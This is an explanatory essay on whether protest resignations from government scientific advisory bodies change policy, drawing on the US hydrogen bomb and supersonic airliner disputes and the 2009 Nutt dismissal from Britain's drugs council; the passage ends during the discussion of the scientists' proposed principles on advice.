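# Do protest resignations from government technical advisory bodies change policy?

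## Advisory bodies, protest resignations and how to judge their effect

A technical advisory body is a committee of outside experts that makes recommendations but does not decide policy. Some are required by law, and others are set up because a minister wanted one. Governments keep hundreds of them, on subjects ranging from vaccines and air pollution to nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. Members usually work in universities, hospitals or industry, and meet a few times a year to review the evidence and tell officials what they think it supports. Officials may not follow the advice. A member sometimes responds to this, or to a government dismissing the people who gave the advice, with a protest resignation, which means leaving before the term ends and publicly giving the disagreement as the reason.

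Protest resignations attract attention, but it is much less clear whether they change anything else. The adviser gives up a seat, access to the body's papers and a say in its next recommendation, and may gain an audience, while the government is left with a vacancy.

### What governments want from a committee

*Scientific Advisory Committees* (2018), a short guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, describes an adviser's job as explaining what the science implies about the likely consequences of a policy choice. Policymakers make the choice. *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers* (Gossop and Hall, 2009) points out that British ministers also have no obligation to accept expert advice, and they have often rejected recommendations to raise alcohol taxes.

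Governments want committees partly because the expertise is cheap. Some US panels pay members about $200 a day and others cover only their travel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. Committees also give ministers political and legal protection, because a minister can point to the committee's advice if a decision becomes unpopular or ends up in court. Keith Rizzardi, a law professor who once chaired a federal panel, told Bloomberg Law that the public process helps to build policies that can survive legal challenge. Brian Feinstein, who studies the panels at the University of Pennsylvania, said conservative presidents have often filled them with sympathetic experts to counterbalance career agency staff.

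An advisory committee gives a government political cover only while it looks independent, and a member who resigns publicly puts that in doubt. This is probably a resigning adviser's main source of influence, but it is weak against a government that does not want the cover. The Trump administration ended about 160 federal committees in 2025, roughly 15% of the total, and almost a third of those against the recommendation of the agency concerned. A White House spokesman, quoted in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, argued that during the Covid-19 pandemic the committees "did little to meaningfully inform policymaking".

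### Who appoints members and who can dismiss them

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers most of these bodies. Congress passed it in 1972 out of concern that committees had multiplied and that their workings were neither consistent nor transparent (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, Congressional Research Service, 2024). The current text (U.S. Congress, *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)*, 2022) applies to almost any group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, provided at least one member is not a federal employee. No committee may meet until it has a charter on file that states its purpose, duties, cost and reporting line, and most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them. Meetings must be open to the public, with advance notice, detailed minutes and records that anyone can inspect.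 An agency head must give written reasons for closing a session. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".

A federal official must still call or approve every committee meeting and attend it, and can adjourn it whenever the official thinks the public interest requires. Only the president or a federal officer can decide what to do about the committee's recommendations. Under the government-wide regulations in the eCFR, members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. US advisers therefore have a guaranteed public platform but generally no security of tenure.

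Congress can offer more protection by writing a committee into law. Stuessy and Marchsteiner found that statutes required 58% of the 1,021 committees that agencies reported in the 2023 fiscal year, and an executive order cannot abolish those. Some also have statutory seats, which the law requires the government to fill, sometimes with a particular kind of expert. For example, the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines must include at least two paediatricians and a lawyer who represents vaccine manufacturers. But the government can still leave a statutory committee without members. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of many of its boards in January 2025 and, by that autumn, had left about a dozen empty.

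How far courts will enforce the balance rule is also unsettled. In March 2026 a judge found that the government's remade vaccine committee had likely broken the rule (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026). The government appealed, and its lawyer argued in October that the order had stopped the committee from meeting at all (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). One of the appeal judges could not tell what authority the order rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

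Britain has no equivalent of the 1972 Act. Some bodies are established by an Act of Parliament, such as the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Ministers can set up and close others by decision alone. Guidance sets out how these bodies work. The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) applies "where possible", and a committee that cannot follow part of it should record why. Chairs must make sure that any disagreement the members cannot settle is recorded in the minutes and in what the committee sends to the department. Individual bodies also have their own codes, including the Animals in Science Committee (2023), which advises the Home Office on matters under a 1986 Act on animal experiments.

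British guidance goes further than the American statute on one point. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) leave advisers free to communicate their advice publicly, subject to normal confidentiality, even when it appears to contradict policy. Ministers should explain publicly why they have departed from the advice, and should normally meet the committee's chair before rejecting it. Advisers cannot easily enforce these expectations in court. They also had little protection from dismissal when the principles appeared. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group, argued in its *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) that the home secretary had set a precedent for ministers to dismiss scientific advisers summarily by sacking David Nutt, the chair of the drugs council.

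### Exit, voice and the case for staying

Public resignation is one way a dispute between an adviser and a government can end. George Kenney, an official rather than an outside adviser, quit as deputy chief of Yugoslav affairs at the US State Department in 1992. His resignation letter called American policy on Bosnia "ineffective, indeed, counterproductive" and made the front pages. A dispute can also end in a quiet exit, where the person leaves without making the disagreement public. Anthony Lake and three other aides to Henry Kissinger left that way in 1970 over the invasion of Cambodia, according to The Intercept, which interviewed Kenney and other Bosnia dissenters in 2017.

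Removal means that the government dismisses members, declines to renew them or abolishes the body. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 25 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Open dissent means staying on the body while disagreeing in public, by minority report, testimony or article. Nutt did this until the home secretary removed him, so one dispute can involve more than one of these actions.

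The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes two responses to a failing firm, organisation or state. Members can leave (exit) or complain from within to get the fault put right (voice), and loyalty makes them more inclined to stay and try. An adviser who resigns quietly uses only exit, while one who dissents openly uses voice. An adviser who resigns in protest gives up the seat to make one prominent objection, and afterwards has to argue from outside.

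In a 1974 essay, Hirschman (1980) called the advocacy of voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* "too timid", partly because voice conveys more information than exit. A customer who leaves without a word reveals almost nothing about what went wrong, and Hirschman contrasted the detail that voice supplies with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". The difference matters most where neither side yet knows how to supply what people want, which fairly describes a government asking for advice on a new technology or disease.

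People who argue for staying now quote another remark from the essay, that those with nowhere to exit to will use voice with "special energy and dedication". Hirschman was writing about party activists, who had nowhere else to go and so fought until they had won presidential nominations for Barry Goldwater and George McGovern. The Intercept applied the remark to federal officials. It fits advisers poorly, because a professor who attends a committee four times a year gives up little by leaving and may let the matter drop.

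A later theoretical article, *Taking Voice Seriously*, suggests that being able to leave easily may not be a handicap. It predicts that leaders will respond to dissatisfied members who can leave easily and to those who cannot leave at all, but less so to those in between. That would put advisers in a strong position, but presumably only with a government that wants to keep them. Hirschman also considered rulers who are glad to see their critics go. In his reading, Fidel Castro let disaffected Cubans emigrate because the alternative was to police them. He also cites a study of rural Italy before the First World War, which found that socialist voting and labour militancy were high in the provinces that few people left and low where many did. A committee that loses its most determined critic may likewise become easier to manage.

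Even so, Hirschman had argued in the book that officials resigned from the US government too rarely, and in the essay he saw little reason to revise that view. Kenney and the other Bosnia resigners, by contrast, largely advised officials in 2017 to stay as long as possible and obstruct bad policy from inside. "You're not going to do anybody any good by leaving," Kenney told The Intercept. But advisers who only make recommendations have far fewer ways to slow a policy than officials who draft papers and carry out orders.

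### What can change, and how to tell why

The most obvious sign of a resignation's effect is what happens to the disputed decision, which the government may reverse, amend, delay or carry out unchanged. Even if the decision stands, the rules for handling advice can change, such as who may sit on the body, on what grounds a minister may dismiss them, and whether ministers have to publish their reasons for rejecting a recommendation. These rules can also change without a resignation. Britain rewrote its rules on scientific evidence after the dispute over bovine spongiform encephalopathy, the cattle disease, in which ministers had discounted advice that it might spread to humans. Gossop and Hall describe an official inquiry that recommended committees work in the open.

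The body's credibility is harder to observe because it depends on how other people treat its advice. The signs include whether doctors, courts and insurers still follow the recommendations, whether well-qualified people still accept seats, and whether a shadow panel has formed, meaning a group, often of former advisers, that keeps issuing the advice outside government. The Union of Concerned Scientists is convening two such panels to cover the work of environmental committees. A loss of credibility is also hard to count as a success or a failure, because an adviser who believes the body has become a rubber stamp may want the public to stop trusting it, while one who hopes successors will repair it will not.

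Linking any of these changes to a resignation is difficult, partly because few cases are well documented and partly because resignations tend to happen when newspapers, legislators, litigants and professional societies are all pressing the same point. American aircraft did attack Bosnian Serb forces on a large scale in 1995, but that was three years after Kenney left and followed the massacre at Srebrenica.

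The choice of cases also biases the evidence, in both directions. The United States alone has many thousands of committee seats, and people leave them all the time, but the literature covers the famous departures. Some are famous because something happened afterwards, which makes resignation look more effective than it is. Hirschman assumed that the ability to exit is a source of power, and a list of actual resignations understates that power because it misses the cases where a minister backed down after the chair threatened to resign.

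Most people who resign in protest do so after they have lost the argument. The Bosnia dissenters saw resignation as a last resort. *The Ethical Investor*, a 1971 book on university shareholdings that Hirschman quotes, advocates selling shares in protest only when other attempts to correct a serious wrong have failed. If advisers follow the same rule, their resignations will cluster where the government has already shown that it is willing to ignore them. A poor record in those cases would not prove that resigning is useless, just as a high death rate does not prove that a hospital treating the sickest patients is bad.

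The sample is so small and lopsided that each case has to be judged separately, by asking what would probably have happened had the adviser stayed. Timing is the easiest evidence to get. A reversal within days of a resignation, with nothing else in between, suggests that the resignation had an effect. A reversal that was already under way does not, and one that comes years later is hard to attribute to the resignation without further explanation. The reasons given by the adviser and by whoever changed course also help. Politicians rarely credit a critic, so their silence proves little, but a court judgment or committee report that cites the resignation is strong evidence. An assessment should also list the other pressures at the time and check whether they produced the same result somewhere that nobody resigned.

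The effect of a resignation also depends on who has the power to change the policy. Sometimes a court, a legislature, a public insurer, the electorate or a later government can change it without the consent of the people who made it. A resignation can then matter as a signal or as testimony, even if the minister is unmoved. It does not always help, though. The organisations that challenged the remade vaccine committee had standing to sue because the government had shut them out of its working groups, and an adviser who resigns would presumably find that kind of injury harder to show. If no one else can change the policy, the resignation has to influence the minister, who has usually already heard and rejected the argument.

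## American weapons and science advisers who mostly stayed, 1949–1973

Most of the scientists who advised the US government on nuclear weapons after the Second World War kept their seats even after losing major arguments. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the weapons programme, advised against a crash effort to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled it three months later, and no member resigned in protest. Two decades later, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee argued against a supersonic airliner before Congress while still advising the White House. Congress cancelled the aircraft in 1971, and President Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

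### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Physicists led by Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence began pressing for the "Super", a weapon in which a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, supported them, and the Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisers what it should do.

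J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the advisory committee. Its other members included James Conant, the president of Harvard, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. Eight of the nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should not make that effort.

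The General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for more fissile material and more tactical atomic weapons, so its members had no general objection to nuclear arms. But none of them would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. They thought only full-scale tests could show whether a design worked, though they put the chance of success within five years at better than even. They worried more that a working bomb would have no upper limit on its explosive power, because adding cheap deuterium would always make the explosion bigger, and that nobody could confine its use to military targets.

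The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley signed a majority annex recommending an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be a comparable reply. Fermi and Rabi signed a minority annex, in which they called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed a more flexible policy: the president would declare it wrong to start such a programme and invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the United States could do without inspectors because it would very probably detect a Soviet test.

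*In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), finds gaps in both positions. By making renunciation depend on the Soviet response, Fermi and Rabi implied that America would need the bomb if the Soviet Union had one. The majority denied this, but neither group answered the other's reasoning. None of the eight explained why they now wanted to stop research on the Super after supporting slow work on it since 1947.

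The committee repeated its advice in early December, and DuBridge calculated that the military gain from the Super would be modest. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy about 100 times the area. DuBridge reckoned that thirty atomic bombs would do just as well against any realistic target. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs. With the other costs added, he estimated that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same cost.

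### Truman's decision and the question of resigning

Three of the five commissioners also opposed the bomb in November. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had it and the United States did not. Most of this argument took place in secret. After a senator mentioned the bomb on television, and the *Washington Post* put it on the front page on 18 November, Truman barred government employees and advising scientists from discussing it in public. Harold Urey, a chemist who held no advisory post, could therefore campaign for the bomb in January, while the committee's members, who had studied it most closely, kept silent.

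On 31 January 1950 Truman approved the programme after a seven-minute meeting with the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. Galison and Bernstein call the decision virtually inevitable. Lilienthal told the committee that afternoon, and in his diary he compared its meeting to "a funeral party". Some members asked whether they should resign. Lilienthal urged them not to, and Oppenheimer needed particular encouragement to stay. In other accounts, Acheson asked Oppenheimer and Conant not to resign.

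Resigning probably would not have changed the policy, though it would have given them a little more freedom to speak, since in March the commission forbade its consultants to discuss even the unclassified technical side of the Super. Members of the House cheered Truman's announcement, and a poll taken around that time found 73% in favour and 18% against. The day after the announcement Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union, and on 10 March he secretly agreed to speed up the programme. Twelve prominent physicists protested openly in early February and asked for a pledge that America would never use the bomb first, but the government made no such pledge.

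The members who stayed went to work on the weapon they had advised against. Oppenheimer, the former chairman, recalled in *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954) that they turned immediately to the technical problems of carrying out Truman's order and "never again raised the question of the wisdom of the policy." They recommended a plant that could make material for either kind of bomb. In spring 1951, after new ideas had rescued a design that looked close to failure, Oppenheimer called a meeting in Princeton where the commissioners, the Los Alamos staff, Teller and others agreed on a programme.

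Oppenheimer wrote this while defending himself against accusations that he was a security risk, and he had good reason to stress how cooperative the committee had been. Even so, it is hard to find anything the members did from their seats in these years to restrain the hydrogen bomb. Their continued access did give Oppenheimer one more chance to argue for restraint. In 1952 he chaired a State Department panel that favoured postponing the first test, but the government went ahead with it that November. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a rival weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's overruled advice had been basically correct, but by then the United States and the Soviet Union had been building the weapons for two decades.

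### What the advice cost Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer left the committee in mid-1952, when his term ended, and stayed on as a consultant to the commission. A year later Lewis Strauss, who had fought hard for the Super as a commissioner in 1949, became the commission's chairman. On 23 December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*, he could resign or defend himself before a security board, and he asked for the hearing.

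Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing friends and donations before 1943, which the government had known about for years. But the commission also cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In an exchange reproduced in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, challenged Oppenheimer's portrayal of the committee's opposition as qualified and not permanent. Robb quoted the majority annex, which said that a super bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that the annex had opposed the programme itself. In June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against restoring his clearance.

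Removing Oppenheimer this way did more damage than taking away a committee seat would have, because the government used his confidential advice as evidence against him. Physicists at the University of Illinois warned that April that such penalties would stop advisers from giving honest opinions. It is hard to establish whether the penalties had this effect, because an adviser who softens a report seldom records doing so. Nobody knows whether a protest resignation in 1950 would have protected Oppenheimer, and it might have brought the investigation forward.

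### A committee inside the White House

The suspension also ended Oppenheimer's eligibility for the Science Advisory Committee of the Office of Defense Mobilization. In 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower moved that committee into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members ran panels drawing on several hundred scientists. According to the appendix to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), their main purpose was to give the president and the budget office a check on agencies' claims about their own projects.

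Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, who wrote the book, were both physicists. It grew out of the student protests of the late 1960s, when von Hippel was teaching at Stanford and Primack was a student there (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021, *Citizen Scientist*). They sympathised with advisers who spoke out, but they also documented how well the confidential system could work. Eisenhower declined to deploy a missile defence system after consulting the committee. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for one in 1960, and his science advisers quickly talked him out of it.

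Presidents became harder to persuade as the Soviet lead in space disappeared and refusing a weapon became politically riskier. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director to see President Johnson. All but one opposed deploying missile defences, and Primack and von Hippel report that Johnson was not impressed. That September McNamara announced a "light" system aimed at China. In the same speech he named seven of the scientists as opponents of a heavier system against the Soviet Union, but did not mention that six of them also opposed the light system.

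The government can use an adviser's name to support a policy the adviser argued against. Primack and von Hippel found that advisers who directly contradicted official statements had usually done so only after an official misquoted them by name. Several senior figures went further in March 1969, when Hans Bethe, Herbert York and two former presidential science advisers, James Killian and George Kistiakowsky, testified against missile defence to a Senate subcommittee. Nixon's revised missile defence plan survived in the Senate that August by a single vote, and a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union restricted such systems.

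### Kistiakowsky's break with the Pentagon

Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had advised Eisenhower, was the only one of those four witnesses who had broken with the Pentagon in protest. In summer 1966 he helped lead a secret study of the Vietnam War under Jason, a group of academic scientists who consulted for the Defense Department. The scientists concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not working, and suggested a barrier of electronic sensors to stop supplies from moving south. McNamara attached their conclusions to a memorandum urging Johnson not to increase the bombing. Johnson continued the bombing, and the military also adopted part of the barrier.

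The advisers had hoped to replace the bombing but instead added another weapon to the war. One leader of the study, whom Primack and von Hippel do not name, told them "I was a dupe" and reported resigning from every government advisory post because of the experience. Kistiakowsky stopped working for the Pentagon in early 1968 and made clear that the war was the reason.

Johnson cut back the bombing on 31 March 1968, within weeks of Kistiakowsky's break. But the timing is weak evidence that the break influenced him, because the Tet Offensive, a large communist attack that began in January, had by then turned much of Washington against the war, and Johnson faced a serious challenge for his party's nomination. Work on the barrier technology continued without Kistiakowsky.

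Leaving had a clearer effect on Kistiakowsky himself, because it freed him to spend his time persuading Congress and voters. He testified within about a year of leaving, and he later chaired the Council for a Livable World, which raises money for candidates who support arms control. He did not need to leave in order to testify, since York and Bethe appeared at the same hearings without making such a break.

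### What Garwin kept confidential

The US government began funding a supersonic passenger aircraft in 1963, and Kennedy set limits on its noise and sonic boom. Boeing could not build an economical aircraft within those limits, and by the late 1960s the planned weight had risen from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds. Nixon commissioned two reviews when he took office in 1969. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, chaired one of them, and his panel recommended ending the development contracts. Nixon kept the report secret and announced in September that the programme would continue.

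Garwin did not resign or release the report. He spoke publicly after the president's science adviser, DuBridge, had mentioned the report and several congressional committees had invited Garwin to testify. Primack and von Hippel's chapter *The Supersonic Transport* describes his testimony, which relied on technical facts about the aircraft. He went through the contract to show how the Federal Aviation Administration had relaxed its requirements each time Boeing missed them. He also described the noise in terms that newspapers could use. The aircraft would produce 125 decibels on a scale of perceived noise, against a limit of 108 for new subsonic jets. Because the scale is logarithmic, a gap of 17 decibels means about fifty times the sound energy, so one take-off would equal about fifty jumbo jets taking off together.

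Garwin seems to have thought that the report belonged to the president, but that he could still give his own judgement of an aircraft the public was paying for. He was stricter about military secrets. Before he and Bethe published an article criticising missile defence in 1968, he sent the Pentagon the talk behind the article. He asked for comment rather than clearance, but accepted guidance on which weapons information was classified.

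DuBridge, who had signed the majority annex in 1949, advised privately in March 1969 that the aircraft had neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance. But a year later he wrote that he now shared the president's faith that American industry would solve the aircraft's problems. He told one critic in the House, "Congressman, I am a soldier."

Garwin wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited the aircraft's supporters in Congress. The Senate rejected the funding by 52 to 41 in December 1970, and both chambers ended the programme in March 1971. This was a large change from late 1969, when Congress easily approved the funds even though the other review, also highly critical, was already public.

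Several other people helped defeat the aircraft. William Shurcliff, a physicist who worked only from public information, had run a citizens' campaign against the sonic boom since 1967, and Primack and von Hippel thought he was perhaps the most effective scientist in the fight. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May 1970 about possible damage to the upper atmosphere and kept his job. Fifteen well-known economists objected to the cost, and environmentalists made the aircraft an issue in the 1970 elections. Primack and von Hippel concluded that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money, and that expert testimony settled the matter. Garwin's position inside the government brought his evidence extra attention, but opponents might well have defeated the aircraft without him. The project would almost certainly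 have survived longer if every scientist had behaved like DuBridge.

The report came out only in August 1971, after environmental campaigners had sued for it. Their lawsuit had changed the rules on scientific advice that April, when a federal appeals court ruled that the White House science office was an agency covered by the Freedom of Information Act.

### The end of the committee

On 26 January 1973 the White House announced that it would disband the President's Science Advisory Committee and abolish the science adviser's post, along with the Office of Science and Technology, which supported both. The American Institute of Physics reported in *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* that some of the adviser's duties would pass to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation. The reorganisation took effect on 1 July.

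The usual explanation is that Nixon disbanded the committee to punish the scientists. Stever wrote in his memoir, *In War and Peace* (2002), that an immediate reason was "certainly" that current and former members had publicly challenged the president on missile defence and the supersonic aircraft. Von Hippel, who knew Garwin well, wrote in an obituary, *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, that Nixon did it "probably in significant part" because Garwin had gone public. Neither cites a statement by Nixon giving that reason.

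The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because Congress had cancelled the aircraft almost two years earlier. Nixon had just won re-election and was cutting the White House staff as a whole. The same plan abolished the offices for emergency planning and space policy. Nixon also abolished the Office of Science and Technology, although its last two directors had defended the aircraft, one of them by recruiting 34 scientists and engineers to sign a statement against the Senate vote. The committee had been losing influence since at least 1967. Public dissent probably made it easier to abolish and removed any wish to save it, but it is less clear that the committee would have survived if its members had stayed silent.

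Garwin's case only partly supports the advice that Primack and von Hippel gave in *The Advisor's Dilemma*, a chapter on the ethics of advising. They argued that advisers should warn the public about policies that threaten its health and welfare, and speak up when officials mislead it or suppress information. They acknowledged the main objection, that an outspoken adviser might be replaced by a "yes man", and answered that advisers habitually overestimate how much influence they will have later. The case supports them on the aircraft, because the confidential report had failed and the public testimony helped. But Garwin risked his colleagues' influence as well as his own. They lost their committee too, while he went on advising the government for decades. He was chairing a State Department panel on arms control when the George W. Bush administration dismissed it in 2001, according to the Union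 of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001).

Congress spent three years repairing part of the damage. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics opened an inquiry in July 1973, the month the changes took effect, and published its first report, *Federal Policy, Plans and Organization for Science and Technology*, in 1974. After Nixon resigned, the National Academy of Sciences pressed Gerald Ford's White House for a replacement. In May 1976 Ford signed the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act, which created the Office of Science and Technology Policy, with a director subject to Senate confirmation. Because a statute established the office, a president could no longer abolish it through a reorganisation plan that Congress failed to block.

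The law gave outside advisers no such protection. No standing council of scientists reported to the president again until 1990, under George H. W. Bush, and von Hippel thinks the new council has never been as influential as its predecessor was in the early Cold War.

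## The British drugs advisory council after its chair was dismissed in 2009

On 30 October 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD). Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology, had criticised the government's drug policy in public while advising on it, much as Garwin had done over the supersonic airliner. The council had 31 members, and at least seven others resigned in protest over the next five months. The drugs that Nutt and ministers had argued about stayed in the same legal classes, but the government wrote new rules on how ministers should treat advisers. One resignation left a statutory seat empty while ministers were hurrying to ban another drug.

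### The council and the drug classes

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires the council to keep the misuse of drugs under review and advise ministers on how to prevent it. Its remit covers treatment, education and research as well as the criminal law, and it can take up a subject without a minister's request. According to the council's *Annual Report* for 2009–10, the home secretary must consult the council before asking Parliament to change the list of controlled drugs. In 2009 the Act required at least 20 members, who are unpaid, including people with experience of medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, pharmacy, the pharmaceutical industry and chemistry.

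The Act puts controlled drugs into classes A, B and C, which set the maximum penalties. David Omand, a former head of the Home Office civil service, listed these in his *Report of the 2010 NDPB Review of the Advisory Council* (2010), which the Home Office commissioned. Possessing a class A drug such as heroin carried up to seven years in prison, class B five years and class C two. Dealing carried up to life for class A and 14 years for classes B and C. Moving cannabis from C to B therefore raised the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five but left the maximum for dealing unchanged.

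Ministers had nearly always taken the council's advice on how to classify drugs. Omand found that they had rejected it in only two years. In 1978 the council wanted to move cannabis from Class B to Class C, and in 2009 it wanted to keep cannabis in Class C and move ecstasy from Class A to Class B. Each time, ministers chose the higher class.

### Cannabis, ecstasy and a lecture

The government had moved cannabis from class B to class C in January 2004. Soon after becoming prime minister in 2007, Gordon Brown made it known that he would move it back, before the council had considered the question. Charles Clarke, a former home secretary, later called that an error, according to The Independent's *Johnson under fire as more advisers threaten to resign*. In January 2008 the council's chair, Michael Rawlins, complained to Brown that ministers were prejudging a review they had commissioned. The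 council advised leaving cannabis in class C, but the government moved it to class B from January 2009. It accepted the council's other 20 recommendations on the drug.

Official figures did not suggest that putting cannabis in class C had encouraged young people to use it. The Labour MP Lynne Jones pointed out in *Scientific Advice and Government* (2009) that reported use among people aged 16 to 24 fell from 25.3% in 2003–04 to 18% in 2007–08. Use might have fallen anyway, so this does not show that class C was the better policy.

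Nutt became chair in October 2008. In early 2009 he published an article comparing the risks of taking ecstasy with those of riding a horse, and Jacqui Smith, then home secretary, made him apologise. The government's chief scientific adviser wrote to Smith to object to her criticism of Nutt in Parliament. In February a council report recommended moving ecstasy to class B, and the government refused. Johnson later told MPs that the Home Office had accepted 11 of the report's 13 recommendations. In December 2010 Omand found that the council was still waiting for a full response to those 11.

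Nutt gave a lecture at King's College London in July 2009, and an edited version was published on 29 October. *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009) reported that Nutt described cannabis as carrying a "relatively small risk" of psychosis. He also criticised the government for treating alcohol and tobacco separately from illegal drugs, and argued that those who wanted ecstasy in a lower class had "won the intellectual argument". Johnson dismissed him on 30 October. He explained in a letter to *The Guardian* that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy".

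Johnson also told the Commons that Nutt had started a debate in the national media without notifying the Home Office, according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. Johnson later conceded that the department had known about the article and the lecture in advance, as Lib Dem Voice's *Alan Johnson rejects Evan Harris' claim that he misled MPs over Nutt* reported. The director of the centre that hosted the lecture said Nutt never mentioned his role as chair.

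Johnson argued that a chair who attacks a decision after losing the argument makes it harder for ministers to use the council at all. Many people agreed with him. In *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009), the think tank Civitas rejected the charge that Johnson had suppressed Nutt's freedom of expression. The Conservative opposition thought Johnson should have acted sooner. Their position mattered to anyone thinking of resigning, because an election was due within months and the Conservatives were likely to form the next government.

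### Who left and who waited

Les King and Marion Walker resigned over the weekend after the dismissal. King, a chemist, had run the Forensic Science Service's drugs intelligence unit and worked with the council for 15 years. He thought governments had used the council "as a rubber stamp, a poodle", according to Progressive Britain's *Tripping over Nutt* (2009). Walker, a pharmacist, ran a drug treatment service in Berkshire.

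The remaining members then wrote to tell Johnson that a majority had serious concerns, that some were unsure whether they could "in good conscience" continue, and that they wanted assurances about how ministers would treat their advice. Johnson met them on 10 November and did not reinstate Nutt. Three more members resigned: Simon Campbell, a chemist who had led research at Pfizer; John Marsden, a research psychologist; and Ian Ragan, a former research director at the drug company Eli Lilly. All three had reportedly argued for Nutt's reinstatement (Corbyn, 2009, *Government seeks to patch up relations with scientists*).

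The press counted five resignations that autumn, but the council's annual report lists seven departures besides Nutt's. The two missing from the press count were Anita Nolan, a dentist, and Peter Martin, a consultant on substance misuse. The report gives no reason for either departure, so they may have left quietly in protest or for reasons unrelated to Nutt. Polly Taylor, a veterinary surgeon, and Eric Carlin, who ran the charity Mentor UK, also left in spring 2010 over disputes that grew out of the one over Nutt's dismissal.

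Most members stayed, partly because Johnson had made concessions. In a joint statement with the council on 11 November, he promised not to prejudge its reports, and to write to all its members with his reasons before announcing that he would reject their advice. The council told the science minister in February that the statement had "allayed many of the concerns". Other members had only postponed deciding whether to resign. Taylor told Chemistry World (*Rules for treatment of scientific advice in UK government unsatisfactory*) that she and several others were waiting to see what principles the government would publish.

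Johnson had good reason to make concessions to the remaining members. After the November departures the council had 23 members and the law required 20, so four more resignations would have taken it below the minimum. Ministers were under pressure to ban new "legal highs" and could not do that without consulting the council. King and Walker's resignations had presumably made the threat of more resignations believable, but the remaining members were the ones who could stop the council working. This fits Hirschman's view that the ability to leave gives people power. The concessions were procedural, though, and Johnson would not give way on Nutt.

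Neither drug has changed class. Cannabis is still in class B and ecstasy in class A. In November 2010, after a Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition had replaced Labour, a Home Office minister told the House of Lords that the government did not intend to review the classification system (Hansard's *Tuesday 9th November 2010* (2010)). Nutt would almost certainly not have changed either drug's class by staying quietly in his post, since ministers had rejected the council's advice when all 31 members were there to argue for it.

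### The scientists' principles and the government's

The dismissal had more effect on the rules on scientific advice. On 6 November 2009, 28 senior scientists, including Martin Rees, the president of the Royal Society, and Robert May, a former chief scientific adviser, published principles that they wanted the government to sign. Under these principles, reported by Corbyn (2009) in *Scientific advisers demand fresh start with Government*, members of advisory committees would remain free to speak publicly, provided they respected confidentiality and made clear when they were not speaking for the committee. Disagreeing with policy "cannot be grounds for criticism or dismissal". Ministers would not normally reject a report before publication, and would give their reasons openly if they rejected it later.

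David King, another former chief scientific adviser, refused to sign. He feared that a duty to explain every rejection would make ministers less willing to ask scientists for advice. He also thought advisers should not publicly criticise ministers for rejecting their advice, because voters had elected the ministers, not the advisers.

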